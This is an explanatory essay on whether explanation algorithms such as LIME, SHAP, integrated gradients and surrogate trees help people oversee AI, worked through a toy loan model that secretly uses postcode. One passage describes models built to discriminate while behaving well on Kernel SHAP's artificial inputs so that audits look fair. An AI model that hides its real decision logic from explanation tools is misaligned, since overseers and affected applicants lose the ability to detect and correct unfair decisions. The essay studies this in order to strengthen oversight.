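# Do explanation algorithms help people oversee AI systems? What they show about features, rules, training data and counterfactuals

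## The overseer's task and what explanations are said to add

An explanation algorithm is a program that takes a machine-learning model, usually with one of the model's outputs, and returns a human-readable account of that output. For instance, a bank's credit model turns an applicant's details into a score, but the score alone gives a loan officer little information. An explanation algorithm might report that income raised the score and existing debt lowered it. The field that develops these programs is called explainable AI, or XAI.

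Much of the practical interest in these programs comes from human oversight. Many organisations that use AI for serious decisions have a person check it, such as a radiologist who reads a scan after the software has read it, or a moderator who reviews posts that a classifier has flagged. This person, the overseer, can reject an output, correct it or have the system changed. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, warned in its *TechDispatch* (2025) that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. A common claim is that explanations would help the overseer monitor the model better by letting her see into it.

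Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output with the tools available, and override or stop it (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14*). According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

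### Accepting and rejecting

The simplest formal picture of the overseer's job comes from Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems in which people and models share decisions. They describe oversight as a policy, meaning a function that returns one of two verdicts:

ρ(x, y, z, f) → accept or reject

Here f is the model, x its input, y its output and z the overseer's own expertise. In the running example, a moderator of an online forum sees a message (x) and the model's classification of it as hate speech (y). She uses her knowledge of irony, context and the forum's rules (z) to decide whether she agrees.

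Punzi and colleagues observe that in many cases the overseer has no access to the model f or does not consider it, which reduces the policy to ρ(x, y, z). A moderator in this position can do little except compare the verdict with the message. Suppose the model flags a message because it contains the name of a minority, and the message also happens to be hateful. She correctly accepts the flag, but she cannot see that the model will also flag a harmless message containing the same word. Giving her the model would not solve this directly, because a large neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers. Explanation algorithms are meant to give her something readable in place of f.

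Knowledge of the model is also only part of what an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system or its effects. They hold that it works only if this person has the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and the intention to reduce the risk. Explanations bear on the knowledge, which they write explainability could "arguably" improve. An explanation algorithm does not give more time to a moderator who has a few seconds per message, or stop her manager from counting every override against her.

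So far the overseer has judged one output at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, calls this real-time oversight. In systemic oversight, a person watches the system over many cases and intervenes by retraining it, redesigning it or changing how people use it. The framework adds a layer for compliance officers, who enforce legal and contractual duties. Its example is software that looks for acute bleeding in head scans. A radiologist overrides a false alarm for one patient. A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of false alarms over time, and a committee may then restrict the software to certain groups of patients. A radiologist who notices such a pattern while correcting single reports can pass it on to those in charge of systemic oversight.

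Some failures exist at only one of these levels. In a hiring example from the same seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, distinguish the risk to an individual applicant from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination. A reviewer may spot a bad match between a person and a job, but she can't spot discrimination in the same way, because it is a property of many decisions. Punzi and colleagues point out that a performance figure for the whole model can also mislead the overseer, because a change in the incoming data may affect only some of the cases.

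### A loan model with a known fault

An invented model, small enough to check by hand, illustrates the difficulty. It scores loan applicants on three features, each either 0 or 1. I is 1 for a high income, D is 1 for low debt, and P is 1 for a postcode that counts in the applicant's favour.

Score = 0.2 + 0.3·I + 0.2·D + 0.2·I·P

The model approves a loan if the score is 0.6 or higher. Its fault is that the last term of the score uses postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity or some other trait that has no place in a lending decision. This makes postcode a proxy feature, and the overseer's task is to find out that the model uses it.

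| Applicant | Other postcode (P = 0) | Favoured postcode (P = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 0.7, approve | 0.9, approve |
| High income, high debt | 0.5, refuse | 0.7, approve |
| Low income, low debt | 0.4, refuse | 0.4, refuse |
| Low income, high debt | 0.2, refuse | 0.2, refuse |

Later sections return to one applicant, who has a high income, high debt and a postcode outside the favoured area (I = 1, D = 0, P = 0). She therefore scores 0.5, and the model refuses her. A loan officer who sees only her details and the refusal has no reason to be suspicious, since high debt is an ordinary ground for refusing a loan.

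The fault is hard to detect because, as the table shows, postcode changes the decision in only one row. For applicants with a high income and low debt, it moves the score from 0.7 to 0.9, which doesn't change the decision. For applicants with a low income, it has no effect on the score, because the term multiplies P by I. An officer who works case by case would have to compare this applicant's file with that of someone from a favoured area with the same income and debt, and notice that the decisions differed. An officer who compares approval rates by postcode would see a gap sooner, but she would still have to rule out that people in the favoured areas earn more.

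### The claim about explanations

Punzi and colleagues argue for explanations because an overseer who sees only predictions and their uncertainty has minimal tools against several errors that overseers make. Some overseers doubt the model too much and become more inclined to reject its outputs with every mistake they see, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Others monitor too little and merely carry out the model's recommendations. When decisions concern people from vulnerable groups, overseers may skip the check or confirm the stereotypes they already hold.

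Explanation algorithms are meant to let the overseer "peer into the machine", as Punzi and colleagues put it, and learn which features the model relies on, what rule-like logic it follows, which training instances particularly influenced its learning, and how one could change the input to get a different prediction. For the refused applicant, a feature attribution would divide her score among income, debt and postcode, while a rule explanation would give an if-then condition that covers her refusal. A training-influence explanation would identify earlier loans without which the trained model would have scored her differently. A counterfactual explanation would describe an applicant whom the model approves and who is as similar to her as possible.

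Punzi and colleagues then conclude that explanations have given people a better understanding of the machine, "thus improving their ability to monitor it". They cite one work for each of the four kinds of explanation: Lundberg and Lee on features, Guidotti and colleagues on rules, Koh and Liang on training instances, and Warren and colleagues on changes to the input. They cite none for the improvement in monitoring, although they word it as an established result. This is a small lapse in a long survey that is mostly about other things, but it leaves the part of the claim that matters most to an overseer without evidence. Later, in a list of open problems, they write that overseers rarely receive any suggestion of why they should accept or reject a prediction. They count explanation methods as first steps and say this is "far from a solved problem".

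An explanation improves oversight only if it matches what the model actually computes, a property called faithfulness. The overseer must also read it correctly, and what she learns must improve her verdicts. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. A loan officer may overlook postcode in a faithful explanation that lists it fourteenth among twenty features. Another officer may understand that postcode counts and still accept the refusal because she thinks postcode is a fair measure of risk. Worse, an unfaithful explanation that omits postcode could reassure an officer who had begun to wonder whether the model used it.

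Gaube and colleagues are more cautious about the same inference. They treat an explanation as one cue alongside system logs, uncertainty estimates and automatic alerts. For any cue, they ask whether overseers have it in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also list the limited effectiveness of explainability among the obstacles to oversight, and write that explainability does not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

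### What "better monitoring" could mean

The claim is hard to test while "monitor" remains vague. The word could refer to at least four abilities, and researchers can measure each of them:

- Predicting the model. The overseer looks at a new input and forecasts the output. Researchers call this test forward simulation and count the correct forecasts.
- Catching wrong outputs. The overseer accepts or rejects a series of outputs, and researchers who know the right answers compare her verdicts with them.
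- Finding a faulty model. The overseer decides whether the model as a whole has a defect. Researchers can put a defect into some models on purpose, a planted fault, and count how often people detect it and how often they raise the alarm over a sound model.
- Correcting the model. The overseer changes the model, its features or its training data, and researchers measure how the new version performs on the cases that the fault used to spoil.

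A gain in one of these need not bring a gain in another. A loan officer who can predict every cell of the table above has all the information she needs to find the fault, but she will report it only if she considers the use of postcode a fault. Another officer might catch a questionable refusal because she knows the neighbourhood, without ever learning the formula. Correction is harder still, because in a real data set, deleting the postcode column may achieve little if another column, such as distance to the nearest branch, carries much of the same information.

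The abilities also belong to different jobs. Catching wrong outputs is the daily work of real-time oversight, while finding and correcting a faulty model are part of systemic oversight. An overseer does not normally have to do forward simulation at work. It tests her understanding, which is the middle step in the argument from explanation to understanding to monitoring. Punzi and colleagues view the overseer's task narrowly, as identifying undesired behaviour rather than diagnosing it, and they discuss correction under a separate heading. Their claim therefore does not strictly extend to repairing a model, though an organisation that pays for explanations may well hope for that too.

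### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Counting how often an overseer is right can be a badly misleading measure of how well they catch wrong outputs, though this looks like the easiest of these abilities to measure. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, without explanations, and then reviews a comparable set with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
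|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs she rejects (of 20) | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs she accepts | 8 | 11 |
| Right outputs she rejects (of 80) | 16 | 9 |
| Right outputs she accepts | 64 | 71 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 76 | 80 |

Her accuracy rises by four points, so the explanations would look successful in a study that measured only accuracy. But she now misses 11 errors, up from 8. She gets 80 of the 100 outputs right, the same number she would get right by accepting them all without reading them.

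Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates sensitivity from the response criterion, which the accuracy figure combines. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for overseers of AI. The theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some evidence that something is wrong, and that she rejects the output when this evidence passes a threshold. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold sorts them perfectly. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion (c) is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

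*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models play the overseer, defines the terms in a way that fits human overseers equally well. A hit is the rejection of an error, and a false alarm is the rejection of a correct answer. If H is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects and F the share of right outputs that she rejects, the standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

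d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a proportion of one half, negative below that and positive above it. Without explanations, the overseer has H = 12/20 = 0.60 and F = 16/80 = 0.20. This gives z(H) = 0.25 and z(F) = −0.84, so d′ is about 1.09 and c about 0.29. With explanations, H falls to 9/20 = 0.45 and F to 9/80 = 0.1125. The sensitivity d′ is again about 1.09, while c rises to about 0.67.

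So on this measure the explanations did not improve her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. They made her more reluctant to reject any output. This raised her accuracy, because most of the outputs were right, but it also raised her overreliance, the share of wrong outputs she accepted, from 40 to 55 per cent.

With explanations, she makes 7 fewer needless rejections but lets 3 more errors through. She therefore does worse overall if a missed error is more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as harmful as a needless rejection. That seems very likely for a missed haemorrhage but may not be for a forum post that stays up an hour too long.

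An explanation that helps might lead the overseer to reject 15 of the 20 wrong outputs and, as before, 16 of the 80 right ones. Her sensitivity would rise to about 1.52, and she would miss only 5 errors. But she would give 79 correct verdicts, one fewer than with the explanation from which she learned nothing, so accuracy alone would rank the two explanations in the wrong order.

The signal detection formulas assume that the evidence varies equally among wrong and right outputs, which may not hold. Someone also has to decide beforehand which outputs count as wrong. Langer and colleagues stress that for unfair outputs this means choosing a standard of fairness. In the loan model, one standard is to judge applicants by their scores without the postcode term. The refused applicant still scores 0.5, so her refusal is correct, but her counterpart in the favoured area drops from 0.7 to 0.5, so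 that approval is the error. Another standard is to give everybody the treatment that the favoured area gets, which makes her refusal the error. An overseer who accepts her refusal is therefore correct under the first standard but misses an error under the second, even though the fault in the model is the same.

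## Feature attributions: how they are computed and what they can establish

Software usually shows a feature attribution as a bar chart, with features that raised the score on one side and those that lowered it on the other. Three widely used methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, compute attributions in different ways. All three compare the input with something else, and in the loan example the choice of comparison determines whether the officer sees that the model uses postcode.

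### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs only the model's outputs and no access to its inner workings. The idea is that even a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single input. LIME works in five steps:

1. It describes the input in terms that a person can read, such as which words a message contains.
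2. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. The coefficients of this simple model are the explanation.

If f is the original model, g the simple one and π(z) the weight of copy z, the fit minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies.

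With only three features, LIME can use all eight possible loan applicants instead of a random sample. Suppose it divides an applicant's weight by four for each feature that differs from the refused applicant's. The fitted model then gives income +0.34, debt −0.20 and postcode −0.16, where each number estimates the effect of keeping her actual value instead of switching it. If all eight applicants count equally, debt stays at −0.20 but postcode shrinks to −0.10. For the refused applicant, debt and postcode matter equally, since switching either one would raise her score from 0.5 to 0.7. Postcode shrinks because equal weighting gives more weight to low-income applicants, for whom postcode has no effect.

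Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the original is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the quality of the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The readable terms can also be too limited to explain the model. For example, the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Random sampling also adds some noise. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts it among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

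### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do among other applicants. Adding feature i to the set changes the average by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This change can depend on which features are already in the set, so SHAP averages it over all orders in which one could add the features:

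φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and n is the number of features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. φᵢ is called the Shapley value of feature i.

Lundberg and Lee argue that only this formula gives an additive attribution with all three properties they consider desirable. First, the attributions and the average output add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

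The comparison group for the refused applicant is all eight possible applicants, weighted equally, and their average score is 0.5. Three features can be added in six orders, and postcode comes before income in three of them. In those three, fixing her postcode lowers the average score by only 0.05, because half the applicants still in the average have low incomes and postcode doesn't affect their scores. In the other three, SHAP has already fixed her high income, so fixing her postcode lowers the average by 0.10. Postcode's attribution is the mean change over all six orders, −0.075. The same procedure gives +0.175 for income and −0.10 for debt.

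These numbers add up to zero because her score happens to equal the average. Income gets the largest bar and postcode the smallest, although changing her postcode alone would reverse the refusal and no change to her income would.

An exact calculation requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets of features, which is feasible for three features but not for a photograph. Lundberg and Lee therefore propose approximations. One of them, Kernel SHAP, resembles LIME's regression but uses the weights that produce Shapley values.

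### Integrated gradients

Attributions can also be computed from a neural network's gradient, which takes less computation. For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. If the loan formula accepts values between 0 and 1, the refused applicant's gradient is 0.3 for income and 0.2 each for debt and postcode, so postcode and debt rank equally.

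Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object that plain gradients can miss a feature that made all the difference. In their example, a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

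IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, it assigns x the full attribution of 1. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), and 20 to 300 runs of the network are enough to approximate them.

Both results in this example are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change at x = 2, which is zero, while integrated gradients measures how much x contributes to the difference in output from the reference, which is all of it. Sundararajan and colleagues also describe a case where their method and SHAP give different results with the same reference. The output is the smaller of two features, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the entire output to the first feature, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat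 subjective".

### Compared with whom?

The loan example shows how much the attributions depend on the reference. The table gives the refused applicant's Shapley values against four references. Where the reference is a single applicant, integrated gradients gives the same values.

| Reference | Its score | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight applicants, equally weighted | 0.5 | +0.175 | −0.10 | −0.075 |
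| Low income, high debt, other postcode (0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| High income, low debt, favoured postcode (1, 1, 1) | 0.9 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| High income, high debt, favoured postcode (1, 0, 1) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

When the reference is the applicant with zeros throughout, postcode gets an attribution of zero, because the two women live in the same kind of area. An officer who sees only this explanation sees no sign of the fault. Postcode accounts for half the shortfall of 0.4 when the reference is the ideal applicant, and for the whole shortfall when it is the applicant's counterpart in the favoured area. The small bar in the first row is an average over all eight possible references, four of which share the applicant's postcode.

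Every row is arithmetically correct, so checking the calculation would not protect the officer, and following the usual advice would not either. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero, which in many applications means setting every feature to zero. In the loan model, that reference is (0, 0, 0), which hides the fault completely. The most revealing reference is (1, 0, 1), but an officer who knew to choose it would already suspect postcode.

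A related choice is whether to explain the score or the decision. If we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and compare the refused applicant with all eight, debt and postcode each get −0.29 and income gets +0.21. Postcode, which had the smallest attribution for the score, now ties with debt for the largest.

Even then, income gets a sizeable bar for a refusal it did not affect, because the model refuses anyone with high debt outside the favoured area, whatever their income. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls such a feature irrelevant, meaning that it appears in no rule that guarantees the output without superfluous conditions. The paper shows that irrelevant features can get non-zero Shapley values and that relevant ones can get exactly zero, which is more worrying for an overseer. Its sequel, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023),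 proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, users cannot conclude from a positive bar that raising the feature would raise the score, or from a bar of zero that the model ignores the feature. Many users draw both conclusions. As an example from medicine, the paper cites Liu and colleagues, who inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

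The main theorem rests on three conditions:

- Completeness. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference.
- Linearity. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that it would get from its own function alone.
- A rich enough class of models. The class must contain models that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear, meaning made up of straight segments, elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks qualify.

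SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes that the reference includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. Because it further assumes that features vary continuously, it does not apply directly to the loan model.

An overseer who sees only the attribution may have to tell whether the model's score rises or falls with a feature near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that whatever rule she uses, her guaranteed hit rate is no higher than her worst-case false-alarm rate, so the rule guarantees her no more than a coin toss would. The same is true for any other two ways the model might respond to the feature near the input.

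In a model with one feature, for example, completeness fixes the feature's attribution at f(x) − f(x′), the difference in height between two points on a curve. That difference doesn't determine whether the curve is rising, falling or flat at x. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution across the population. The average score is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so her attribution is +2. Any change in x would lower her score, because 2 is the maximum, but the positive attribution might lead her to conclude that a higher x would raise it.

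This is a worst-case result, and networks trained in practice might behave better than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a very simple family of one-feature curves, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and used attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image results are weaker evidence against these methods than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and a radiologist would look at whole regions.

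The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. They reliably show whether the model responds to a sufficiently small change in one feature, but they can fail for larger changes.

Direct queries escape it for a simpler reason: the theorem restricts what one can infer from the attribution alone, and an overseer who runs the model on a changed input has other information. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the output cannot change faster than some known rate L, then n random queries within a distance δ of the input detect a response of size ε with probability

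1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect it about 92 per cent of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that one varies together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90 per cent.

In the loan example, a single query is enough to show that the refusal depended on the postcode. The officer changes the postcode on the refused application, runs the model again and sees an approval. Computing the first row of the table above required the scores of all eight possible applicants, which would have shown her the entire model. But she needs permission to query the model and some idea of which feature to change.

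### Correlated features and impossible applicants

The loan example has so far treated the features as independent, but in real data they rarely are. When features are dependent, v(S) has two possible meanings, which Kumar and colleagues call conditional and interventional. Suppose the bank also records the distance to the nearest branch, which the model ignores but which matches postcode exactly.

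A conditional method averages only over applicants who resemble the refused woman on the features in S. Knowing her distance to the branch is then as informative as knowing her postcode, so the two features share the credit. Postcode drops from −0.075 to about −0.033, and distance also gets −0.033, although the model never uses it. Together they get −0.067 rather than the −0.075 that postcode got alone, and income shifts slightly too. Kumar and colleagues prove that listing an exact copy of a feature as a separate feature changes the other attributions, so two fairness audits of effectively the same model would report different numbers.

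An interventional method replaces features one at a time, regardless of how they occur together in real life. It gives distance an attribution of zero, which is correct in the sense that the model ignores distance. But it also runs the model on nonexistent applicants who live in the favoured area and have another area's distance to the branch. Such inputs never appeared in training, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet those outputs enter the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave well on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, which makes the explanations look fair.

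Neither option is right for every overseer. If a model uses branch distance as a stand-in for postcode, a conditional method can give postcode a non-zero attribution even though the model never receives it, as long as the analyst includes postcode among the features to explain. This helps an overseer find proxy features but misleads one who wants to know which column to delete. Software does not always make the choice clear. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, but Kernel SHAP estimates them by assuming the features are independent, which makes it interventional in practice.

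Shapley values can have problems even when features are independent. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies together independent features, each with an average of zero, all of them get the same Shapley value, even if one is far larger than the others.

### When methods disagree

Computing an attribution involves so many choices that two methods can easily explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

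The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but little about differences in the numbers themselves, which 24 of them considered not directly comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures such as feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. In the loan example, the top two features are income and debt in the explanation against all eight applicants, and debt and postcode in the one against the ideal applicant. The two explanations have a feature agreement of 0.5, although SHAP produced both.

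Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four real data sets with a range of models and found that the methods often disagreed. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists responded to conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Both groups were small, and the interviews relied on memory. Still, an overseer who can choose freely among conflicting explanations can choose the one that supports the verdict she already had in mind.

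*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but methods can agree without being faithful to the model. For example, two methods that both compare the refused applicant with (0, 0, 0) agree perfectly, and both miss the postcode.

### Summaries with a stated meaning

Defenders of feature attributions can reply that much of this criticism judges the methods against claims that were never made for them. A Shapley value of −0.075 for postcode correctly measures how much postcode contributes, averaged over all orders, to the difference between this score and the average score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, organises the field in a similar way, by matching each choice in a method's design to a question, such as "Compared to what?" for the reference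 and "Which neighbourhood is local?" for the altered copies in LIME. On this view, the methods that Krishna and colleagues found to disagree are often answering different questions correctly.

The reply is strongest when the overseer wants to know each feature's share of a total. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from a customer's credit features, where it makes sense to ask how much each feature added to the premium. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is easy to interpret because it is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Debt enters the loan formula in this way, so its Shapley value is 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.10.

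Attributions can also give an overseer a suspicion to check by other means. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. One explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99 per cent of the examples containing "Posting" were in the atheism class. An overseer can see that the classifier has a problem without knowing the exact weight of "Posting".

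Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, accept that explanation tools help with debugging but reject the larger aim of explaining opaque models to their users. They argue that if a simple model matched the original completely, the original would be understandable, so a separate explanation is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown". This goes too far, because it treats every omission as an error. A summary can leave things out and still be exact about what it includes, as the Shapley values are. The harder problem for defenders of these tools is that overseers seldom ask how much each feature contributed. A loan officer concerned about discrimination wants to know whether the decision would have been different if the applicant had lived in another postcode, but her software's default comparison may measure something else, with no warning.

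### Repairs and extensions

Interactions can also be reported separately. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, described a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg on n-Shapley values, which add terms for groups of up to n features. If no interaction in the model involves more than n features, these values recover its structure exactly. For the refused applicant, the second-order version gives income +0.20, debt −0.10, postcode −0.05 and a further −0.05 for income and postcode together. From the last term, the officer can see that the effect of postcode depends on income. Ordinary Shapley values hide this by splitting the term between the two features. But a model with 20 features has 190 pairs, and a deep network may combine features in much larger groups. Von Luxburg concluded that the guarantees hold for simple models, which hardly need explaining, but become useless for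 complex models, where explanations are needed.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) examines the axioms themselves and shows that those in common use tend to force different methods towards similar attributions. A new method built on the same axioms is therefore unlikely to improve much on existing ones. If it is complete and linear, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to it.

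*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends the negative results to correlated features. It proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that every pair of features is ordered. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, the existence of equally good models that rely on different features. Suppose branch distance tracks postcode closely and the bank retrains its model every quarter. One quarter's model may rely on postcode and the next, equally accurate, on distance. A faithful ranking must then change when the model does, while a stable one is wrong about one of the models unless it leaves the two features unranked.

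The paper, which has computer-checked proofs, finds that only two families of compromise are possible. One uses an ensemble, a collection of models trained for the same task, and the paper's method, DASH, is the best available trade-off within that family. A ranking based on many models may not fit the model that refused the applicant. But a tie between postcode and branch distance would be useful to the person who decides what data the bank collects, as a sign that a model can rely on either.

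## Rules and counterfactuals: how they are found and what they leave out

Feature attributions divide a model's score among its input features. A rule explanation gives conditions under which the decision stays the same, and a counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would reverse the decision.

For the refused applicant, who has a high income, high debt and a postcode outside the favoured area, a correct rule is "if debt is high and the postcode is outside the favoured area, refuse". The rule holds whatever her income is. She also has two counterfactuals that each change a single feature, one with low debt and one with a favoured postcode. An officer who sees only the counterfactual about debt never learns that postcode matters. What the officer learns therefore depends on how the software searches and which of the correct answers it displays.

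### A tree that imitates the whole model

The most ambitious rule explanations cover every case at once. A global surrogate is a simple model, often a decision tree, that someone trains to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one, so that the overseer can read the tree in place of the model. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, propose an algorithm that grows such a tree in four steps:

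1. It fits a probability distribution to the training inputs, so that it can generate new ones.
2. It starts with a tree that gives every input the most common output.
3. For each branch, it generates inputs that belong there and runs the original model on them.
4. It splits a branch with the yes-or-no question that best separates the outputs, and repeats this until the tree reaches a set size.

The generated inputs matter because few real ones reach the deeper branches. In one example, a model of diabetes risk had 404 training patients, so a branch five questions deep would contain about a dozen of them on average.

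The usual quality measure is fidelity, the share of held-out inputs on which the tree T and the model f agree:

fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[T(x) = f(x)]

For yes-or-no outputs, Bastani and colleagues use the F1 score instead, which accounts for both missed and false positives and has a maximum of 1. Their trees scored between 0.84 and nearly 1 on six medical classifiers. Fidelity measures how well a tree matches the model, not how well it predicts what happens to patients. The diabetes model had an F1 score of only 0.24 against patients' real outcomes, so a tree that copied it perfectly would also score 0.24 against them.

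In the loan example, three very different surrogates have the same fidelity:

- Approve if income is high.
- Approve if income is high and debt is low.
- Approve if income is high and the postcode is favoured.

Each surrogate agrees with the model on seven of the eight possible applicants, but only one mentions postcode. The surrogate based on income and debt disagrees with the model only on applicants with a high income, high debt and a favoured postcode. If they make up 2 per cent of the bank's applicants, its fidelity is 98 per cent, but an officer who reads it will see an ordinary lending policy and no sign that the model uses postcode.

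The income-and-debt surrogate also makes all its errors inside the favoured area, where it is right for only three of the four types of applicant. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found gaps between groups of up to 13.5 per cent in the accuracy of global surrogates on real data, even when the original model had learned from equal numbers of people in each group. An overseer looking for discrimination should therefore ask for the surrogate's fidelity for each group, since the average can be excellent even when the tree is inaccurate for the group she most needs to check.

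The choice among equally good trees can depend on chance. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them in pairs, on average 52 per cent of the questions matched. With ten times as many generated inputs, the figure rose to 67 per cent. They prove that the trees converge as the number of inputs grows if no two questions tie for best. The loan model has such a tie, because debt and postcode separate the high-income applicants equally well when all eight applicants are equally likely.

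A surrogate can even match every output of a model while misrepresenting how the model decides. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, or agreement on outputs, from internal fidelity, or agreement on how the decision comes about. If branch distance again matches postcode exactly, a tree that splits on distance has perfect external fidelity, although the model does not use distance. An overseer who trusts the tree and has the distance column deleted will not change the model's decisions. The usual check on internal fidelity compares the surrogate's feature rankings with the model's, so it has the same problems with correlated features as feature attribution.

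Surrogates can still help find faults. Bastani and colleagues used their tree to find a causal problem in the diabetes model, and a physician then confirmed it. A suspicious branch is worth investigating, but a tree without one is weak evidence that the model is sound.

### Local trees

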